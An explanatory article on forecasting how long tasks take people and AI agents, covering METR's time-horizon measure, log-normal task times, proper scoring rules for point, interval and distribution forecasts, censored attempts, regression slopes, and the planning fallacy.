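# Forecasting how long tasks take people and AI systems, and scoring the forecasts

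## What a forecast of task time predicts

A forecast of task time is a prediction, made before the work ends, of how long the work will take. Software teams make such forecasts to plan projects. AI researchers now use the same unit, hours of human work, to express how capable an AI system is. This double use causes confusion because "a two-hour task" can mean a person's working time, a machine's running time, the time of a person working with a machine, or the level of difficulty at which a machine fails half the time. These numbers can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same piece of work.

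METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out software and research work on their own. It times paid professionals as they do tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and publishes the comparison.

### One bug, four durations

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's founding paper on the subject, includes a small real bug in a data-analysis program. The program crashed because it tried to save a plot into a folder that did not exist, and the fix was to add a step that creates the folder. A maintainer who regularly worked on the program fixed it in 5 minutes, while a contractor who had never seen the code took 81 minutes. Both repairs got full marks.

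*Human completion time*, or task length, is how long a person with relevant skill takes to finish a task without AI help. Both people had relevant skill, but their times differ by a factor of 16, so someone has to decide whose time counts. On the issues where Kwa and colleagues had both times, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers, partly because they had to work out what the project's tools were. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractor's time than the maintainer's. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explained the choice of people by saying that timing a random person off the street would tell you little, since such people don't do these tasks in the real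 world.

*AI running time* is the wall-clock time an AI agent (a model inside a program that lets it run commands and edit files) spends on a task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured it with a timer the agent could not access, which ran from when the agent received the task until its session ended. The result depends heavily on the model and the set-up it runs on. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model writes), which take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on consumer hardware. Any running time for the folder bug therefore applies only to a given model on a given set-up. For this reason, METR declines to publish exact running times and says only that agents are typically several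 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Assisted time* is how long a person takes when they may use AI tools. In a January note on the limits of METR's measurements, Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026) says it includes prompting, waiting for output, checking the output, and writing some of the code by hand. For a small bug, checking could easily take most of the time. In the 2025 experiment, maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to judge a submitted repair, and contractors needed 8. A maintainer who can fix the folder bug in 5 minutes would therefore save almost no time by using an AI agent, however fast it runs. The contractor facing 81 minutes could save much more if he can tell a good repair from a bad one, though contractors' marks agreed with each other much less than maintainers' did.

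The *time horizon* describes an AI system, whereas the other three describe the work of a person or system on a task. It is the human completion time at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. The folder bug took the contractor 81 minutes, about twice that horizon, yet o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on it over six attempts. Another issue from the same program, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in 30 runs. Both results are consistent with the horizon, because it summarises performance over many tasks and results on single tasks can be far from the curve.

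### The 50% time horizon

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI system succeeds, $t$ is the human completion time of the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ is the slope. Because the logarithm is base 2, the inner bracket is the number of doublings by which $t$ falls short of $h$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Each doubling of $t$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-b}$. METR runs each system several times on each of about 230 tasks, then picks the $h$ and $b$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same formula with natural logarithms and a slope $\beta$,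 where $b = \beta \ln 2$.

Take a system with $h$ = 2 hours and $b$ = 0.6. An 8-hour task lies two doublings above the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and $p = 1/(1+e^{1.2}) = 1/4.32$, or about 23%. Other lengths work the same way:

| Human completion time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

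Solving the formula for task length gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 5 times shorter, or about 24 minutes. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

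The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a system that gets better at very hard tasks can have a shallower slope and a *lower* estimated 80% horizon. METR called the 80% number "kind of an afterthought" in its January note. Extrapolating the example above to 99% would give a horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure isn't meaningful. METR estimates in the note that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, which is more than its entire suite.

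The horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. Many readers instead take it to be how long an AI can run, or work unattended, before it breaks down, a misreading METR corrects in the first answer of its list of frequent questions. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in ten minutes, or run all night and fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares horizons with running times. METR's 50% horizon for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. These figures don't conflict, but neither can be used to check the other, because users interrupt, agents stop to ask questions, and most requests are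 small.

How long an AI system runs also depends partly on its instructions, so a long run is weak evidence that it completed a hard task. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to spend about sixteen times longer on the same tasks, it ran about twelve times longer and scored better on only 23% of them.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point loosely describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, though its method section gives the correct 50% definition. But OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks of more than four hours. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.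 METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the horizon chart measures neither the number of jobs AI can displace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover, though people have cited it to support claims that large.

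### Why durations go on a logarithmic scale

Times for the same task vary more by factors than by fixed numbers of minutes. A time can't fall below zero, but one mistake can add hours, so most people take similar amounts of time and a few take far longer. Kwa and colleagues found that human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. In a March post, METR estimated that the times of single attempts have a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms, which puts about 80% of attempts within a factor of 3 of the task's underlying length.

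This skew makes the mean larger than the median. For a log-normal distribution, the mean equals the median times $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. With $\sigma$ = 0.78 the factor is 1.36, so if half of all contractors would fix a bug within 100 minutes, the average time is about 136 minutes. The average is higher because a slow attempt can take 400 minutes, which is 300 above the median, while no attempt can be more than 100 minutes below it.

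METR averages on the logarithmic scale too. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times: it averages the logarithms and converts back. Two attempts of 30 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 and an ordinary mean of 75. Rein's reason, in the AXRP interview, was that very slow attempts should not dominate the estimate. The choice has consequences. METR's January note reckons that ordinary means would make its averages about 25% longer. (That this is less than 36% is presumably down to small samples, which often miss the slow attempts.)

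Forecast errors are also better measured on a log scale than in minutes. The log error of a forecast is the logarithm of the predicted duration divided by the actual duration. For a task that took 100 minutes, forecasts of 50 and 200 minutes have log errors of −1 and +1 in base 2, which are equal in size. In minutes the errors are −50 and +100, so a forecaster judged on minutes does better by guessing low. When tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, as METR's do, errors in minutes on the long tasks also outweigh all the others.

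However, people pay for total hours, and adding median forecasts can underestimate that total. Someone planning ten independent tasks, each with a median of 100 minutes, would budget 1,000 minutes by adding the medians, but the expected total is about 1,360. The budget would be about six hours below the expected total even if each forecast were as good as possible on the logarithmic scale.

### Ways of asking for a forecast

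The most common request is for a single number. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. It is also ambiguous, and the skew makes the ambiguity worse. A forecaster who holds the log-normal belief above could honestly answer 54 minutes (the most likely value), 100 (the median) or 136 (the mean). The wording matters even more when it changes whose time is being forecast. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled human professional than for itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about three times longer. If an evaluator doesn't make clear who or what will do the task, the resulting error can be larger than the forecaster's own.

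An interval adds a lower and an upper bound, ideally with a probability attached. Based on METR's measured spread, an 80% interval for a single contractor's attempt at the 100-minute bug would run from about 37 minutes to four and a half hours. An interval doesn't show which values inside the bounds are most likely, or how far outside them the time could fall. If the forecaster gives no probability, it also doesn't show how often the time should fall within the bounds. The time labels on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, are bands of this kind: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. To get a length for each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each band's ends, which turns "one to four hours" into two hours. The top band has no upper end, so they set one at 16 hours.

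A full distribution assigns a probability to every possible duration, and an evaluator can calculate all the other forms from it. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so a forecaster would often pick a shape such as the log-normal and supply two numbers. The shape then determines the tail without anyone having thought about it. A distribution of finishing times also leaves out work that nobody finishes, unless the forecaster adds a separate probability for that. This matters because only 286 of 558 timed human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. Rein mentions survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, as one remedy. It would treat a contractor who gives up after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, whereas METR's usual method drops the attempt.

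A forecaster can instead give the probability that a task will exceed a threshold, such as the chance that the bug will take a contractor more than four hours. Under the log-normal belief above, this probability is about 13%. This kind of forecast suits a manager with a deadline, and anyone can check it with a single yes or no. But it covers only one point on the distribution, so it doesn't show whether an overrun would mean five hours or five weeks. It is also easy to confuse with the output of the horizon curve, which is a probability attached to a number of hours too. The curve gives the chance that an AI system *succeeds* at a task whose human completion time is already known, and doesn't predict how long anyone will take.

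The least demanding forecast is a ranking, which predicts only which of two tasks will take longer. Garikaparthi used rankings to test whether language models that misjudge durations in seconds can still put tasks in the right order. A ranking gives no information about how long either task takes or how large the gap is, but for AI running time it has the advantage of staying the same when a faster server speeds up every task by the same factor. Its difficulty depends almost entirely on which pairs the evaluator chooses. Garikaparthi's randomly chosen pairs often differed by a factor of two to four, and models ranked them almost perfectly using rules of thumb such as "code takes longer than summaries". He replaced them with 26 harder pairs, including two coding tasks that had taken 5.63 and 5.69 seconds. That gap is so small that a wrong answer reveals very little about the forecaster.

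## How a duration forecast can be scored

The simplest way to score a single-number forecast is *relative error*, the size of the miss divided by the time the task took. If a task takes 60 minutes, a forecast of 30 has a relative error of 0.5 and a forecast of 120 has a relative error of 1.0. Both miss by a factor of two, yet the high forecast scores twice as badly. The gap grows with larger misses. A forecast ten times too low scores 0.9, while one ten times too high scores 9. No low forecast can score worse than 1, because even a forecast of zero minutes misses by only the full length of the task.

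A forecaster can therefore improve their average by guessing low. For the bug with a median repair time of 100 minutes and METR's log-normal spread (σ = 0.78), someone who knows the distribution perfectly could report several different numbers:

| Forecast | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1.00 |
| 54 minutes (most likely value) | 0.56 |
| 100 minutes (median) | 0.77 |
| 136 minutes (mean) | 1.09 |

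Reporting the correct mean scores worse than claiming that the bug will take no time at all.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Gneiting (2009) shows that the best forecast under this measure, which he calls absolute percentage error, is the median of a reweighted distribution. The reweighting divides the probability of each duration by the duration itself. For a log-normal distribution, this lowers the median by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2)$, here from 100 minutes to 54, which is the most likely value. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, accordingly accept mean relative error for estimates of the most likely effort but not for estimates of the median or mean. Software engineers have long used it to compare estimation methods, although *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion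 MMRE* (2002) found that it fails to pick the best one. Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual time raises the best forecast above the median, to 184 minutes for the bug.

*Log error* is the same size whether a forecast is too long or too short by a given factor, so forecasts of 30 and 120 minutes for a task that took 60 get errors of the same size. The best forecast is the median if an evaluator averages the sizes of the log errors, and the geometric mean if the evaluator averages their squares. For a log-normal distribution, the median and the geometric mean are equal.

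### Which number to ask for

Gneiting shows that a well-informed forecaster can lose to one who repeats the same number every day if nobody specifies what a point forecast stands for. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset that averages 1. A "statistician" who knew how the values arose forecast the correct mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist narrowly won on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and won by a factor of about 18 on error relative to the outcome. An "optimist" who always forecast 5 won when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead. The statistician lost because the mean was the wrong number to forecast under these scores. A forecaster with the same knowledge who chose the best number for each score came first on all of them.

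The evaluator can avoid this by announcing the score in advance, so that forecasters can work out which number to give. The evaluator can also ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that is lowest on average for someone who reports it honestly. Squared error in minutes works for the mean, and absolute error works for the median.

The same problem affects measures of whether forecasters tend to estimate too high or too low. In *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen simulates 10,000 runs of a project whose effort is log-normal, with a most likely value of 162 hours, a median of 209 and a mean of 236. He then averages the signed relative error, (actual − estimate)/actual. An estimator who gives the most likely value shows a 12% overrun, one who gives the median shows a 14% underrun, and one who gives the mean shows a 28%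 underrun. All three estimators know the project's effort distribution exactly, so an average overrun of 12% isn't evidence of optimism unless the evaluator knows which kind of estimate people were giving.

For median estimates, Jørgensen suggests using the median of the signed log errors, which is zero when half the tasks run over and half run under. He knows of no practical equivalent for estimates of the most likely value, which is a problem because he thinks developers may give that value when simply asked for an estimate.

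A planner may want neither the mean nor the median but a time that the work has only a 10% chance of exceeding. This is the 90% quantile, and *pinball loss* is the usual score for it. For a forecast $x$ of the quantile at level $q$ and a realised time $t$, the loss is:

$$L_q(x,t)=\begin{cases} q\,(t-x) & \text{if } t > x\\ (1-q)\,(x-t) & \text{if } t \le x\end{cases}$$

At $q$ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for every minute a task runs past the forecast and 0.1 for every minute it finishes early. The 90% quantile for the 100-minute bug is 272 minutes. With that forecast, the loss is 0.1 × 172, or about 17, if the repair takes 100 minutes, and 0.9 × 128, or about 115, if it takes 400.

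Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the 90% quantile they actually believe. Raising the forecast by one minute adds 0.1 to the loss if the task finishes earlier than the forecast and subtracts 0.9 if it finishes later. These effects balance when the task is nine times as likely to finish earlier as later, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. At $q$ = 0.5 the two rates are equal, and pinball loss is half the absolute error.

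Pinball loss works equally well on logarithms, because the 90% quantile of the log times is the logarithm of the 90% quantile of the times. This isn't true of means, so squared error on log times rewards forecasting the geometric mean (100 minutes for the bug). A manager who needs the ordinary mean (136 minutes) has to ask for it separately.

Gneiting also discusses a looser rule from survival analysis, which counts a forecast as right if the actual time falls between half and double the forecast. For log-normal times, the best forecast under this rule is again the median. The rule is easy to explain, but it treats a miss by a factor of 2.1 the same as a miss by a factor of 50. A high success rate is impossible when times vary a lot. With σ = 0.78, even a forecast of the true median would be right only 63% of the time.

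### Intervals

A forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the actual time for 90% of tasks. The share of intervals that contain the actual time is the *hit rate*. Measuring it reliably takes many tasks, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 13% chance of 16 or fewer hits on 20 tasks. The hit rate is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster could get exactly 90% by giving nine intervals that run from one second to a century and a tenth that is certain to miss.

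Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argue that a forecaster should aim for the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated. Their standard for a score is that it should be *proper*, meaning that nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their real belief. If $S(P,t)$ is the penalty for forecasting the distribution $P$ when the outcome is $t$, then a forecaster who believes $Q$ must find that

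$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[S(Q,t)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[S(P,t)] \quad\text{for every } P.$$

The score is strictly proper if only $P = Q$ reaches the minimum. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so their signs are the other way round.)

For intervals they propose the *interval score*. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for landing outside it:

$$\text{IS} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(y-u,\,0)$$

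Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval, $y$ is the actual time, and $\alpha$ is the probability left outside the interval, so a 90% interval has $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a penalty rate of 20. For a 90% interval, the score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses of $l$ and $u$ as forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles. Using the logarithms of $l$, $u$ and $y$ makes the score depend on ratios of times rather than differences in minutes.

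Suppose two forecasters both give log-normal forecasts with a median of 60 minutes, but A uses σ = 0.8 and B uses σ = 0.3. Their 90% intervals extend 1.645σ either side of the median on the natural-log scale, so A's runs from 16 to 224 minutes and B's from 37 to 98. On the log scale, the intervals are 2.63 and 0.99 wide.

If the task takes 70 minutes, both intervals contain it, so each forecaster's score is just the width of the interval. B scores 1.0 and A scores 2.6, and the lower score is better. If the task takes 150 minutes, A still scores 2.6, but the result is ln(150/60) = 0.916 above the median and B's interval extends only 0.493 above it. B misses by 0.423, which adds a penalty of 20 × 0.423 = 8.46 to the width, for a score of 9.4. B scores better than A for any result between about 34 and 107 minutes.

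It takes an average over many tasks to show who has the better judgement. If the times had METR's spread of 0.78, A would average about 3.2 and B about 6.0, and B's "90%" intervals would contain only 47% of results. If the true spread were 0.3, B would average 1.2 and A 2.6. A's intervals would then contain practically every result, so checking only whether they contained too few would not reveal that they were too wide to be informative.

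Gneiting and Raftery's simulation shows that neither hit rate nor average width alone is enough to judge interval forecasts. They compared three methods of making 95% intervals for a process whose uncertainty changes from one step to the next, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three had hit rates within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. A method that used the same interval at every step scored 16.1 (lower is better), and one that adjusted the width to the current uncertainty scored 9.6. The third had the narrowest intervals on average but scored 10.6, because it shrank them to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

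### Whole distributions

If a forecaster gives a full distribution, the *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the result. For a log-normal forecast measured in log time, with median $m$, the score is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(\ln t-\ln m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The left-hand term rises with the forecaster's stated uncertainty, and the right-hand term penalises misses in proportion to how certain the forecaster was. When the task takes 150 minutes, A scores 1.35 and B scores 4.38. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a difference in log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the standard measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. The gap of 3.03 means A's distribution gave the actual result about 20 times the density B's did.

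The logarithm is essential because using the density itself as a reward isn't proper. A forecaster would then do best by putting all the probability in a narrow band around the most likely value.

Rounded data can make even the logarithmic score unreliable. If people record times to the nearest quarter of an hour, a forecaster can put narrow spikes of density at 15, 30 and 45 minutes and get almost arbitrarily good scores. Gneiting and Raftery report that something like this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probability of each recordable value, rather than a density, avoids the problem.

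The logarithmic score also depends only on the density at the result. A forecaster gets no credit for putting a lot of probability on 140 minutes when the task takes 150. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does give credit for being close. For any deadline, a distribution implies a probability that the task will be finished by then. The CRPS takes that probability, subtracts 1 if the task was finished by the deadline and 0 if it wasn't, squares the difference, and adds up the results over all deadlines:

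$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability of finishing by $z$, and $\mathbf 1\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 for deadlines at or after the result $y$. With $z$ and $y$ in log time, the two forecasters score as follows:

| Score (lower is better) | A, 70 min | B, 70 min | A, 150 min | B, 150 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval score | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
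| Logarithmic score | 0.71 | −0.15 | 1.35 | 4.38 |
| CRPS | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The three scores rank A and B the same way each time but give different weight to a single surprise. Under the CRPS, B's score for the bad miss is only a third worse than A's. Under the logarithmic score, a few such misses can outweigh a long run of good forecasts, and a single result that B had called impossible would make B's average infinite. The logarithmic score suits a planner for whom an unforeseen overrun is a disaster. The CRPS penalises a forecaster less harshly when the centre of the forecast is good but the tails came from an arbitrary choice of curve.

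The CRPS can also compare distributions with single-number forecasts, because for a single number it reduces to the absolute error. A forecast of just "60 minutes" would score 0.15 on the 70-minute task, which is better than A's score, and 0.92 on the 150-minute task, which is worse than both forecasters' scores.

None of these scores can fairly compare forecasters who worked on different tasks, because some tasks are harder to predict. Meteorologists adjust for this with a *skill score*, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the spread of past results. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. Giving every forecaster the same tasks removes the need for this adjustment.

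### Tasks that nobody finished

Many timed attempts end without a finishing time because the person ran out of time or gave up. Each of these attempts gives a *censored duration*, known only to exceed the time already spent. The easy solution is to leave them out. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting the time until an event, does this by multiplying the error on every unfinished case by zero in its definition of average error.

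Leaving out attempts that hit the time limit favours short forecasts, because slow attempts are the most likely to hit it. With the 100-minute bug and a two-hour limit, 41% of attempts would run out of time, and the rest would have a median of 66 minutes. Scoring forecasts on the finished attempts alone would rank a forecast of 66 minutes above the correct forecast of 100.

Another approach keeps the unfinished attempts but counts an error on these only when the forecast was shorter than the time already spent. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) points out that if most attempts are unfinished, a forecaster can get an error close to zero by predicting enormous durations for everything.

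Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, start from the forecast instead. They apply the same cut-off to the forecast as to the attempt, lumping together all the probability beyond two hours into one outcome, "not finished in two hours". They then apply an ordinary proper score. For the logarithmic score, an unfinished attempt costs

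$$-\ln\big(1-F(c)\big),$$

where $1-F(c)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to exceeding the cut-off $c$. With a median of 60 minutes, A gave a 19% chance of exceeding two hours and scores 1.64. B gave 1% and scores 4.56. A finished attempt still gets the usual density score, so a forecaster who predicts enormous times pays for it whenever someone finishes.

The same method works for other scores. For an unfinished attempt, the CRPS adds up the scores only at deadlines before the cut-off, which gives A 0.40 and B 0.53. For pinball loss, the evaluator caps both the forecast and the result at two hours. If an attempt ran out of time, forecasts of three hours and three weeks then both have a loss of zero.

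Scoring an unfinished attempt also depends on why it stopped. Jonkers and colleagues show that no further correction is needed if the evaluator fixed the time limit in advance. The scores remain proper when limits vary from person to person, as long as the limits are unrelated to how long the task would have taken, after accounting for the task's known features. If the evaluator doesn't know what limits applied to the finished attempts, using the CRPS requires an estimate of how the limits vary, but using the logarithmic score does not.

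Methods that weight the data for censoring are common, and their details affect which forecast scores best. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proved that the censored logarithmic score is proper and that a widely used survival version of the CRPS is not. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) gave censored versions of several scores that are proper under certain conditions, including, as Jonkers and colleagues describe them, weights that come from the true distribution of durations. Nobody knows that distribution in practice, so one shortcut is to take the weights from the forecast being scored. When Jonkers and colleagues tried this in simulations with four patterns of censoring, the logarithmic version ranked the true distribution behind a wrong one in three of them. Their own scores, whose weights don't depend on the forecast,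 ranked the true distribution first in all four.

No weighting corrects for people who give up because a task is going badly. A contractor who quits after an hour because they are far from finishing was probably working on a task that takes much longer than an hour, but the score treats the attempt as if a time limit had ended it. Jonkers and colleagues note that one generally can't determine the size of this distortion from the recorded times alone. This is a serious limitation for data like METR's, where about half of the timed human attempts at longer tasks failed. Setting a fixed time limit and paying people to stay until the end would make the forecasts much easier to score.

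Even with a fixed limit, the data can't test a forecaster's beliefs about times beyond it. If the limit is two hours, two people who both give a 19% chance of exceeding it will get identical scores, even if one expects three hours in those cases and the other expects three weeks. The mean depends on those long times, so heavily censored data can't verify a forecast of the mean.

### Why calibrated forecasts seem to underrate long tasks

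Researchers often plot forecasts against actual times and fit a straight line. Whether a slope below 1 means that the forecaster overestimates short tasks and underestimates long ones depends on which variable is on which axis. Researchers may draw that conclusion wrongly, even when the slope is far below 1.

Let $f$ be the logarithm of the forecast and $y$ the logarithm of the actual time. For single numbers on a log scale, calibration means that tasks with forecast $f$ have log times averaging $f$. The actual log time is then the forecast plus an error, $y = f + e$, where $e$ averages zero at every value of $f$ and so has no correlation with it. It follows that $\text{Cov}(f,y) = \text{Var}(f)$. The slope of a regression is the covariance divided by the variance of the variable on the horizontal axis, so regressing actual time on forecast gives

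$$\frac{\text{Cov}(f,y)}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f)} = 1.$$

Regressing forecast on actual time gives

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(f,y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(y)} = R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in log time that the forecasts explain. A calibrated forecaster who explains a quarter of the variance therefore has a slope of 0.25.

Suppose a set of tasks has a geometric mean duration of one hour and a standard deviation of two doublings, while the forecasts have a standard deviation of one doubling, which makes $R^2$ = 1/4. If both are normal on the log scale, the tasks that took 16 hours had forecasts averaging two hours, and those that took just under 4 minutes had forecasts averaging 30 minutes. Grouping tasks by how long they took therefore makes the forecaster look wrong by a factor of eight at both ends, even though the tasks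 with two-hour forecasts took two hours on average.

The apparent bias comes from grouping tasks by how long they actually took. In many of the tasks that took 16 hours, something unforeseeable went wrong, and a forecaster who didn't know which tasks those would be was right not to forecast 16 hours. In the extreme case, a forecaster who can't tell the tasks apart and forecasts one hour for all of them is calibrated and has a slope of zero.

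Raising such a slope from 0.25 to 1 would make the forecasts worse. The forecaster would have to move every forecast four times as far from the one-hour average on the log scale, so a two-hour forecast would become 16 hours. The tasks given that 16-hour forecast would still take two hours on average. The typical (root-mean-square) error would rise from 1.7 doublings to 3.5.

The regression that tests calibration therefore has the forecast on the horizontal axis. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Software researchers have faced the same choice of axis with relative error. *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size* re-examined five data sets and plotted the error against predicted effort, whereas earlier work had used actual effort.

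Random variation between people also lowers the slope of forecast on actual time. METR's spread of 0.78 for single attempts is about 1.1 doublings. If the underlying task lengths have a standard deviation of two doublings, a forecaster who knew each length exactly would explain only 76% of the variance in single attempts and have a slope of 0.76. The slope of actual time on forecast would still be 1.

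Noise in the forecasts, by contrast, lowers the slope of actual time on forecast below 1. If a forecaster gives varying answers to the same question, the random variation spreads the forecasts out without adding information. When the noise has the same variance as the informative part of the forecasts, the slope is 0.5. This is a real calibration error, and averaging several answers from the same forecaster reduces it. Interpreting the slopes that researchers have measured in AI agents therefore requires knowing the direction of the regression and how many answers went into each forecast.

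## How well people forecast their own work

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what they called the *planning fallacy*, in which people feel confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They thought this happens because people mostly think through the task itself, with its steps and likely obstacles, and neglect how long similar tasks took.

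For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours course at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked when each would submit their thesis. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as possible and another assuming everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

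| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 49% |
| *Actual time* | *55.5* | |

On average, the students took 64% longer than their best estimates. Half of them missed even their worst-case date, which nearly all of them should have met. The true average delay was longer, because these figures leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. If those four had each taken 200 days, the average time would be 71 days instead of 55.5.

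The forecasts still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. A coordinator with these records could multiply the next class's forecasts by about 1.6 to correct the average while keeping what the students knew about their own progress.

These were forecasts of a completion date, not of working time, and the two can differ greatly. In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students finished a computer tutorial almost a week after getting the instructions, though the work took only about an hour. An error in forecasting the date is therefore weak evidence about whether they knew how long the tutorial itself would take.

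A "best estimate" is also ambiguous, because the mean, median and mode of a skewed distribution differ, but a stated probability isn't. Buehler and colleagues asked about 100 students to predict when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, the students were 74% certain of meeting their predicted date, but 37% met it. For tasks such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat, they were 70% certain and 43% finished on time. Half of the students knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the result.

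### Why people expect to finish early

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while forecasting. In the usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might arise, and 7% were about past experience, mostly of projects that had gone well.

This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, but what people say while thinking aloud is an imperfect record of how they reach a forecast. Students rarely mentioned their deadlines, even though their forecasts correlated strongly with them (0.87). Those who did mention the past were no more accurate, but there were too few of them for a good test. Professional programmers have similar trouble explaining their estimates. Jørgensen argues in *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* that the step from understanding a problem to estimating the hours is particularly poorly understood.

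The tutorial experiment tested the account more directly. Students forecast when they would finish under one of three conditions:

- With no prompting, they predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8.
- After recalling how close to the deadline they usually finished, they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3.
- After recalling this, working out what date it implied for the tutorial, and describing how they might end up finishing then, they predicted 7.0 days and took about 7.0.

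So students had to connect the past to the task in front of them, not just remember it, and most seem to have had reasons not to make that connection. Those who finished late blamed temporary causes specific to this assignment. However, the third group also had to imagine a slower course of events, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could have produced the effect.

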